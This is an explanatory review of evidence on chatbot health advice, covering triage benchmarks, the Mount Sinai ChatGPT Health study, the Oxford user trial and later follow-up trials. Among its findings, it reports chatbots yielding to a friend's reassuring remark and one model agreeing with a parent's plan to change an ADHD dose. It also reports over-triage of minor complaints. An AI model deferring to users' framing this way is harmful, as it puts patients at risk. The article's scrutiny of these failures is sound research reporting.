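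HealthBench has a related weakness, because OpenAI has published the conversations and the rubrics, and the training data for a 2026 model could include both. Even if OpenAI filters them out, it designs the test and also trains its models to do well at what the test rewards. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* describes a network of physicians who review the models' replies, identify failures and develop criteria for evaluating them. This is sensible and may well improve the advice, but a rising score is then partly evidence that OpenAI has taught its models its own idea of a good answer. Independent tests with other graders are a useful check on that.

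Kim and colleagues found that models tend to share each other's errors, so a model used as a grader might accept a false statement that it would have made itself. HealthBench reduces this risk by having physicians write the criteria, which leaves the grader only narrow yes-or-no decisions. A language model can reliably tell whether a reply recommends seeing a doctor. It is harder to tell whether the reply explains a risk clearly, but doctors also disagree about that, as the two surgeons who graded lung cancer answers showed. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. That level of agreement is good enough for comparing averages over 5,000 conversations, but it gives much less assurance about any single reply. The rubric may also miss a false statement that no physician anticipated.

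The objection about tidy inputs is harder to answer, because a doctor has already decided which details matter in exam questions and published cases. Part of the study by Brodeur and colleagues avoided this by using 76 cases from an emergency department. Adam Rodman, one of its senior authors, stressed in OnPage's article that the team did not pre-process the data. At each stage o1 saw only what was in the record at that point, and it found the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of the early cases. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* that the physicians did so in about 50% to 55%.

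This is good evidence that models can cope with messy records, but clinicians wrote those records after seeing the patient. The *JAMA Network Open* study of 21 models suggests that this helps a lot, since the models' accuracy depended heavily on having examination findings and test results. According to M3 Global Research's summary, the study also found that models tend to settle on a diagnosis too early when several are possible, and concluded that they are not ready to make clinical decisions on their own. Microsoft's researchers noticed the same tendency in GPT-5 and o3, which is why one of MAI-DxO's five simulated doctors has the sole job of raising objections.

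The two *Science* papers and the *JAMA Network Open* study disagree less than their headlines suggest. All three found that models diagnose well once they have the right facts. They differ in how much help the models had in getting those facts, and a member of the public usually gives a chatbot less help than any of the three studies did. Microsoft has begun studies with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should test this more directly than published cases can. Trials with ordinary users have already found a gap between how well a model performs alone and how well people do when they use it.

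### The "high school pupil" comparison

Kılınç's remark that AI has the intelligence of a high school pupil is badly wrong as a statement about medical knowledge. A pupil who guessed on a five-option exam would get about 20%. ChatGPT 4 scored far above the average candidate in Turkey's specialty exam, who has studied medicine for years. Few pupils would solve any of the journal cases, on which experienced doctors with reference books scored 36%.

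It is no better as a statement about intelligence in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The same model scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional. The two percentages measure different things, but the contrast suggests that problem-solving ability is no longer the main obstacle to good health advice. A model can excel at mathematics and still fail to ask a patient for basic information, such as how long a cough has lasted.

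The remark makes more sense if Kılınç meant reliability. Some of the strongest models still guess, rather than decline to answer, on more than half of the hard questions they can't answer correctly. A reply can also leave out the most important advice, and the next reply to the same question may be considerably worse. These faults can matter more than an exam score of 98% to a patient deciding how far to trust a particular answer.

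Three weeks before Kılınç's interview, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the MAI-DxO result an important step towards "medical superintelligence". That goes too far in the other direction, since the system beat generalists working alone on cases they would normally refer to someone else. Neither Suleyman's phrase nor Kılınç's comparison with pupils describes how an ordinary chatbot handles an ordinary health question. Kılınç could test the comparison fairly easily by giving the ten questions to a high school class with internet access and mixing the pupils' answers with the chatbots' before anyone graded them.

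## Tests of whether chatbots recognise emergencies

Triage tests score a chatbot's advice about how urgently a person needs care. Most of the tests described so far don't score this separately, so they can't confirm or refute Kılınç's warning that AI may lead people to wait when they should go to hospital. In a typical triage test, the chatbot reads a vignette (a short written patient case) and recommends a level of urgency, which researchers compare with the level doctors chose.

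### How a good score can hide missed emergencies

Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. Under-triage can delay treatment that a patient needs within hours. Over-triage is usually less dangerous, but it wastes patients' time, worries them and fills waiting rooms.

The counts in this table are invented:

| Correct level | Cases | Rated too low | Rated correctly | Rated too high |
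|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 10 | 5 | 5 | – |
| See a doctor | 90 | 2 | 84 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 100 | – | 95 | 5 |

This system misses half of the emergencies, but it is right in 184 of 200 cases (92%) and under-triages only 3.5% of all cases. The missed emergencies hardly affect its overall accuracy because only one case in 20 is an emergency.

An average error can be just as misleading. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) numbers its four levels of urgency from 1 to 4 and subtracts the correct level from the recommended one. The seven low ratings and nine high ones in the invented example would nearly cancel out in an average of these differences. The paper's main outcome is instead the share of emergencies rated too low, which doesn't improve when a chatbot does well on mild cases. That share isn't enough on its own, since a chatbot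 that sent everybody to hospital would miss no emergencies but be right in only 5% of these cases.

### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested it two to four days later, and *Nature Medicine* published their results in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They used 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and medical history and another that added findings such as laboratory results, which made 60 vignettes.

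The team ran every vignette in 16 variants. The patient was a man or a woman, and Black or white. Some variants included a remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, and some an obstacle to care, such as a problem with insurance or transport. The team started a new conversation for each variant and collected 960 responses.

Three physicians on the team set the correct levels independently, using clinical guidelines, and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90). For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer, and ChatGPT Health did best on those of middling urgency:

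| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses, and all 33 advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. They concerned just two conditions. One was an asthma attack in a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic.

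Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the chatbot under-triaged asthma in 15 of 16 responses when given only symptoms and in 13 of 16 when also given test results. It missed ketoacidosis in five of 16 responses with laboratory results and in none of the 16 without them. It therefore sent ketoacidosis patients to hospital in 27 of 32 responses, although a Healthcare Brew article (2026) says that it didn't send them. The team later tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health caught them in all 128 responses.

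The chatbot's explanations often mentioned the danger and then played it down. In the asthma case, the explanation mentioned that carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly raised but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. People in an asthma attack breathe fast, which normally lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean they are tiring.

The ketoacidosis misses show that the danger Kılınç described exists. The patient's results met the diagnostic criteria and the chatbot's explanations named the condition, but it still told some patients that a visit within a day or two was soon enough. At least one of those replies added that persistent vomiting would be a reason to seek emergency care sooner.

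The study also found a fault in how ChatGPT Health handled suicidal thoughts. Its crisis-line banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes. For a patient who had thought of a specific method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk. The written replies still recommended seeing a professional within 24–48 hours, a level of urgency the physicians accepted for this case.

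### Objections to the 52% figure

The journal's referees anticipated much of the later criticism. In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee objects that the 960 tests were not really separate, because the variants had little effect on the chatbot's answers. The 64 emergency responses, for instance, came from only four vignettes.

The same referee noted that ChatGPT Health looks better once the textbook emergencies are included. Across both sets, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 responses (17%). Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of cases that physicians agreed were emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) referred more cautiously to "a significant number of serious cases". Neither percentage estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general, because a different choice of conditions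 could have given almost any figure.

Another referee argued that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the product is available at all hours and doesn't block urgent questions. Their reply is more convincing for asthma and ketoacidosis than it would be for a stroke, because the first two can worsen over hours without the patient realising how serious they have become.

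The restricted answer format drew the most criticism. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. A referee suggested letting it answer freely. The team kept the letters because they make scoring reproducible, and listed the restriction as a limitation. OpenAI's spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew that the design did not reflect how people usually discuss health with ChatGPT and was a "misleading reflection" of its real performance. Her statement, as printed, included no test results. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, argued that people will use such tools for triage whatever the developer intends, so the tools should be tested to find out where they fail.

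Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection directly. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they gave the 60 ChatGPT Health vignettes to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They compared the original wording with a doctor-checked version written in a patient's style. They also compared letter answers with free-text answers, which two language models converted into letters.

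| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points between formats, but the under-triage rate for emergencies was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. The 50% is less alarming than it looks, because every free-text answer counted as under-triage in that row told the patient to be seen the same day. The scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", so same-day advice was scored as the less urgent of the two. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones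 immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. A doctor reviewed 23 answers, many of them chosen because they were hard to score, and considered 20 safe.

About 60% of the patient-style free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. Nobody answered these questions, because each test ended after one reply. An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation "rescues" triage. In that first test, which used newly written cases, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose the emergency letter for asthma in at most 24% of attempts but recommended emergency care every time in free text. The larger test suggested the opposite, and the current version withdraws the claim as a general statement. OpenAI's objection therefore remains unproven.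 Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is one that scripts the patient's replies in advance, so that the model can ask its questions before researchers score its advice.

They conclude that much of the 52% reflects the format. This is persuasive for the asthma case without test results. Their reviewing doctor did not think it had to be an emergency, and most of the models rated it below one in every format. It is less persuasive for the asthma case with test results. All six models chose the emergency department in all 12 attempts with the original prompt, whereas ChatGPT Health had under-triaged 13 of the case's 16 variants. The format was identical, so the likelier cause is the model ChatGPT Health was running on, GPT-5-mini, which is small.

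Fraile Navarro and colleagues also suggest that the fair comparison for their 16.7% is ChatGPT Health's result on the same single variant of each vignette, where it missed one of four. That comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was, because the variant they used for asthma without test results happens to be the only one of the 16 that it got right.

### Lung disease and mental health

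*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* is one of the most relevant tests for Kılınç's field. It tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on 150 respiratory questions, 50 of which described high-risk situations. *Large language models for late-life depression* used similar measures for 90 responses each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. In both studies, "severe" under-triage is a subset of all under-triage.

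| Under-triage | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok or Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory, all 150 questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Respiratory, 50 high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| The same 50, severe only | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Late-life depression, all 90 responses | 10.0% | 15.6% | 22.2% |
| The same 90, severe only | 2.2% | 4.4% | 7.8% |

These figures are probably better guides than the 52% to how common the problem was in 2026, because they aren't based on only two conditions. On high-risk lung questions, the chatbots gave advice that was not urgent enough between about one time in 12 and one time in five. Their advice was severely lacking in urgency much less often. The samples are still small, and the Wilson confidence interval around ChatGPT's 8% runs from about 3% to 19%.

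In the respiratory study, ChatGPT recognised all the warning signs in 88% of high-risk questions, Gemini in 78% and Grok in 68%. Complete responses to a crisis were much rarer in the depression study, at 12 of 30 for ChatGPT, eight for Gemini and four for Doubao.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is would not help a user spot these errors. In the psychiatric test of 15 chatbots, 95.6% of the confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. ChatGPT Health's average stated confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference largely disappeared once the Mount Sinai team adjusted for case difficulty.

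### Comparisons with older symptom checkers

The Mount Sinai physicians set the standard for ChatGPT Health, but the team didn't measure how often other doctors or nurses would have failed to meet it. Comparisons with symptom checkers, which ask a series of set questions, are easier to find. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online checker of NHS 111, the British health service's urgent advice line. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies. The NHS checker missed one, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. It recommended a call with a nurse, who might well have caught the problem. The checker did better on less urgent cases, where both chatbots rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was. The chatbots' results on emergencies are encouraging, but with only five cases, the true miss rate could be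 as high as about 45%.

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, covers triage tools rather than everyday conversations with chatbots. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% across the studies reviewed, though the lowest figure may come from a definition that counted only potentially harmful errors. No study reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. In one study, the AI tool over-triaged 29% of cases, compared with 57.1% for Ada, an established symptom checker.

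Many chatbots err towards caution. A team at the Technical University of Berlin tested 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 real cases, collecting 9,900 assessments. Over-triage was the main problem, as the title of Bionity's *ChatGPT advises going to the doctor too often for harmless complaints* indicates. Marvin Kopka, who led the study, said that near-perfect exam results had not led to reliable advice for patients. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports the conclusion that ChatGPT is of limited use for a first assessment.

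A chatbot can be cautious about minor complaints and still not be cautious enough about emergencies. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor for 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, but recommended waiting for most of the asthma patients. Making it generally more cautious would reduce the second error but send more people to a doctor unnecessarily. It would be better to train it to recognise which conditions can deteriorate quickly.

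### Children's symptoms

A late 2026 study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* found that AI models were very accurate but gave a few dangerous answers. It covered parents' and carers' questions about children's eyesight and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), so it offers little evidence about emergencies such as breathing trouble or high fever. *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers screened ten families of models with 200 questions and selected four models for further testing: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Two clinicians assessed the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

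The models recommended the right course of action in 477 of 480 answers to standard questions (99.4%) and 339 of 360 answers to more complex ones (94.2%). The clinicians found critical safety failures in eight of the standard answers (1.7%) and 13 of the complex ones (3.6%). Only three standard answers recommended the wrong course of action, so at least five of the eight unsafe answers recommended the right one. An answer can send a child to the right clinic and still include advice that could hurt them. Yesil gives the example of a chatbot agreeing with a parent's plan to change the dose of an ADHD medicine.

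All eight failures on the standard questions came from two groups of related prompts, and all 13 on the complex questions came from two scenarios. There were no failures on other topics, so a parent who asked about one of the affected topics might have faced a much higher risk than 1.7%. Because so few questions caused failures, the study couldn't establish which model was safest.

### How the user's message changes the advice

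Extra medical information helped ChatGPT Health mainly with minor complaints. Adding test results and examination findings cut over-triage of patients who could stay at home from 95% to 34%. For emergencies, under-triage was slightly higher with this information (56%) than without it (47%), a difference that chance could explain. Reassuring details may have contributed to these errors, since the chatbot cited normal potassium and kidney results when it under-triaged ketoacidosis.

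Remarks from friends or family had a clearer effect. In cases where the physicians accepted two levels, such a remark raised the share of responses in which the chatbot changed its usual recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. The paper's abstract describes these remarks as playing symptoms down, but according to its methods section some raised a false alarm instead. Only 21 of the 40 changed recommendations were towards less urgent care, and most of the 40 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In clear-cut cases the remarks did not significantly increase under-triage.

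Some models are far more easily swayed by such a remark. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 the two emergencies without test results, in all 16 variants. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus recommended it for ketoacidosis in all eight variants without the remark but only one of the eight with it. For asthma, it did so in five of the eight variants without the remark and two of the eight with it.

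The patient's race and sex, and obstacles such as lack of insurance, had no significant effect on ChatGPT Health's advice, but the study was too small to rule out a difference by race. In the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, the chatbot under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it deserves a larger test.

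Pressure from the user may also make unsafe answers more likely. In the children's study, safety failures occurred in nine of 120 answers to prompts designed to invite risky advice (7.5%), compared with four of the other 240 answers to complex questions (1.7%). The size of that gap is uncertain because all 13 failures came from two scenarios.

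## Trials in which ordinary people used a chatbot

In every test described so far, researchers scored what the chatbot wrote. But getting the right care depends on what the patient does. The patient has to notice which symptoms matter and include them in the message, and the chatbot has to interpret that message correctly. Then the patient has to understand the reply, believe it and act on it.

The success rates at these steps multiply. Suppose that 70% of people describe their problem well enough, the chatbot gives the right advice 90% of the time, and 60% of the people who get the right advice follow it. Only 38% would do the right thing because of the chatbot (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6), although a doctor who graded its answers to complete questions would give it 90%. People can also do the right thing after a bad answer, by challenging it or calling a doctor anyway, and the grading would miss that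 too.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured people's decisions directly. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and asked them to deal with made-up medical scenarios as if they were at home.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions including a common cold, gallstones, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. For each scenario, they agreed on the right level of care from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each scenario also contained irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

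The team randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, until every group had supplied 600 responses. In each response they chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The conditions were marked correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

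The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without any participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Usual sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Participant names a relevant condition | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | roughly 45% |
| Relevant conditions per participant's response (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
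| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | 42–44% |

(The two percentages for usual sources are estimates from the paper's odds ratio and significance tests. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the first at more than 40%.)

The control group was clearly better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. It was also more likely to name the serious conditions that doctors would want to rule out. The trial detected no difference between the control group and the chatbot users in how often they chose the right level of care. Across all four groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed a difference of about five percentage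 points in either direction.

All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. This is the danger Kılınç warned about, but it also affected the people who used search engines and the NHS website.

News reports concentrated on how often relevant conditions were named, which fell from 95% for the models alone to less than 35% for people using them. The scoring method may exaggerate this fall because a longer list is more likely to include a right answer. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, whereas a model asked for all relevant conditions can easily name more. The level of care is a fairer comparison because each scenario had only one right answer. The models alone chose correctly 56% of the time on average, about 13 percentage points more than people using them, though the difference was not statistically significant for Llama 3. Even if participants had passed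 on every detail and followed every recommendation, they would still have chosen the wrong level of care more than 40% of the time.

### Where the right answer was lost

Bean and colleagues report that the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations. That is roughly 26 percentage points lower than when the chatbots were given the full scenario, and at least 34 points higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition in their answers.

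Part of the first loss came from missing details. The team read 30 transcripts closely and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16 of them. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either because the chatbot asked or on their own initiative. One participant with the gallstones scenario wrote about stomach pains but did not say where they were or how often they came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. (The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that about half the time, mistakes appeared to be the user's. The figure seems to come from these 16 opening messages, which is not the same thing.)

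The chatbots also made mistakes. Two of them focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the chatbot recommended an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency number, neither of which would help someone in Britain.

The second loss occurred when people chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants then named, 39% were relevant. Picking from the suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants' own judgement added very little.

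The results for Command R+ show how separate the two losses are. It mentioned a relevant condition in 73% of conversations, slightly more often than the other two models, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in interviews for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*. People relied on the technology to gather and analyse information but put it together and made the final decision themselves.

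One participant trusted the chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident". Another appears to have withheld information to test its suggestions. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to say. But a participant given the kidney-stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

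People may not notice when a chatbot has failed to help them. The GPT-4o users did worse than the control group at naming the condition, but were more likely to say they would recommend such models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### One headache and two opposite answers

One scenario describes a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Two participants given this scenario used GPT-4o and got opposite advice.

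The first user wrote that they had a terrible headache, that their neck was too stiff to look down and that light hurt their eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache. It advised resting in a dark, quiet room, drinking fluids, taking a painkiller, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

The second participant also mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever. They then asked what to do. GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room or call emergency services because the cause could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

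The first participant didn't mention that the headache started suddenly, which was the most important detail because it is the classic sign of this kind of bleed. But it would be unfair to blame only the participant, because a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is a well-known warning sign of meningitis, which is also an emergency. GPT-4o already had enough information to treat the case as urgent, and it could have asked how quickly the pain began. It might also have given better advice if it had been sent the first message again, so we can't tell from two replies how much of the difference was due to the wording.

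### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted their results. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it got the matching scenario right.

They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 61% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57% of the time. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. They failed to name a relevant condition in different scenarios from the ones that real people found difficult.

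This matters for the experiment that Fraile Navarro and colleagues proposed, in which researchers would script the patient's replies. Scripted replies would show whether a model asks good questions, but real patients may answer those questions vaguely or not at all. Adam Mahdi, the senior author of the Oxford trial, argued in a statement from the University of Oxford (2026) that AI systems need rigorous testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

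One weakness of the trial is that its participants were not ill. Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out in The Star that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Somebody with gallstones knows where it hurts without reading it in a text, and has a stronger reason to get the answer right than a volunteer paid £2.25. But pain and fear could also make their messages less clear.

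### Newer models and follow-up questions

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had phased out the version in the trial and that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit.

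Newer models were no better overall at judging urgency in the Berlin test of 22 ChatGPT versions, *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026). The best was o1-mini, from 2024, at 74%.

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the NHS 111 symptom checker on ten cases in September 2025. The NHS checker flagged three emergencies on its opening page and asked between eight and 22 questions in each of the other seven cases. ChatGPT asked one question, about a sprained ankle, and Gemini asked none. The chatbots had less need to ask, though, because each message already contained the whole case.

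*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google trial, tested whether follow-up questions help. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States described their own symptoms to one of five chatbots, assigned at random and all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One behaved like an ordinary chatbot and left it to the user to volunteer information. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these covered the standard points of a medical history, such as when the symptoms began and what made them worse, and two chose their own questions.

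The researchers counted a list as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one that the user reported getting from a healthcare provider. Doctors checked this for 517 users. The chatbots with standard questions were accurate in 78% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72%, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers reported that these chatbots outperformed the ordinary one by an average of 27.57%, but didn't make clear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The ordinary chatbot's accuracy would be about 59% if the increase is relative and 47% if it is in percentage points. The 59% figure fits the paper's significance tests much better.

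The increase from 59% to about 75% is substantial, and it suggests that chatbots can recover much of the information that users leave out. The 75% is not comparable to the 34.5% from Oxford, which measures what participants concluded. The closest Oxford figure is the 69% of conversations in which a relevant condition came up, but the cases and scoring method were different.

The Google trial did not test whether people can pick the right diagnosis from the list. The Oxford participants did this badly when they had about two suggestions to choose from, and choosing from five might be harder. Breda and colleagues also had no group that used a search engine or no AI at all. Some users already had a diagnosis before the conversation, which may have influenced how they described their symptoms. The chatbots' lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, but the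 doctors could not ask their own questions or look anything up.

So the gap has probably narrowed where the chatbot gathers information, but neither this trial nor OpenAI's figure shows whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot.

### Trials that measured benefit

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that prepares people for a doctor's appointment rather than diagnosing them. It asks about the reason for the visit, explains what is likely to happen, suggests questions for the doctor and writes a summary. The control group used an ordinary chatbot running on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The trial ran in Google's health app from November 2025 to May 2026.

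| Positive ratings | Preparation chatbot | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| User felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| User felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| User was satisfied with the tool | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |

Clinicians who reviewed the conversations gave both kinds of chatbot similarly high safety ratings. This is encouraging, and the evidence comes from people with real appointments, not invented cases. But Google's researchers randomised 5,960 people and analysed only 802, mostly because the others never started or did not discuss their health. The users' ratings come from surveys after 460 conversations.

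Feeling prepared also doesn't guarantee a better appointment, and a follow-up survey two weeks later covered only 95 conversations, 22 of them with the ordinary chatbot. Users' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings, another sign that user satisfaction is weak evidence of good advice. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either kind is better than a printed list of questions, an older method that also gets patients to ask more.

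Chatbots may help more with practical questions about the health system. In the Australian study *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, people randomly assigned to use Microsoft's Copilot averaged 68.2% accuracy across all tasks, hardly more than the 65.9% for people who used Google. When asked to name the government service that handles aged care applications, 38 of 45 Copilot users (84%) were right, compared with 29 of 50 Google users (58%). Copilot users were no better than Google users at finding clinics that offered physiotherapy by video or phone.

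### What a comparison group adds

Random assignment separates the quality of the chatbot from the difficulty of the questions, because every group answers the same questions. In the Oxford trial, chatbot users chose the wrong level of care 57% of the time, but people without a chatbot did about as badly. Without that control group, the 57% figure would have looked like an alarming result about AI.

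The best comparison for using a chatbot is what the person would otherwise have done, such as search online, ask a friend or wait. People's unaided judgement is not very reliable. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies in which people or software decided where to seek care. Laypeople were right in 47% to 62% of cases and language models on their own in 58% to 76%. These ranges come from different studies with different cases, so the gap between them does not measure the benefit of using a chatbot. The Oxford trial suggests that much of the models' advantage could disappear when people use them.

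The result of a comparison can also change with the place and the year. Oxford's control group could use the NHS website, which is free, reliable and in their own language. People with poorer sources might gain more from a chatbot. Bean and colleagues say that AI summaries above search results were still in limited use during the trial. These summaries are now common, so a new control group that searched the web would also be reading AI answers.

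According to the registration of a Chinese trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short cases and gave a diagnosis and a level of care without help. They then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The researchers also gave the cases to 33 physicians and to four models working alone. This design can show how much each tool improves on people's unaided answers and how far the results still fall short of a doctor's.

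The trial has one questionable rule, which excluded anybody who finished in under three minutes with the search engine or under six with DeepSeek. This may have removed more of the careless participants from the DeepSeek group. According to the Huazhong University of Science and Technology entry, the trial ran from April to July 2025, so it tested newer models than the Oxford trial did. The registration lists it as completed but gives no results.

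DHA reported no comparison for Kılınç's study. Three correct and effective answers out of ten would be an improvement if people in Turkey would have found only one by searching the web, but would leave them worse off if they would have found six. Kılınç could test this by having half of a group of volunteers answer the ten questions with a chatbot and the other half with their usual sources. Each half would need to give about 300 independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Oxford found in naming conditions. Thirty volunteers in each half would give 300 answers, but the study would need more people because those answers would not all be independent.

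## Surveys of use and reports of harm

The Oxford volunteers were deciding what to do about invented illnesses, so their decisions could not harm them. Outside a trial, the danger depends on how many people ask chatbots about their health, what they do with the answers and how often that harms them. There are good figures on how many people ask, a few on what they do with the answers and almost none on how often harm follows.

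### How many people ask

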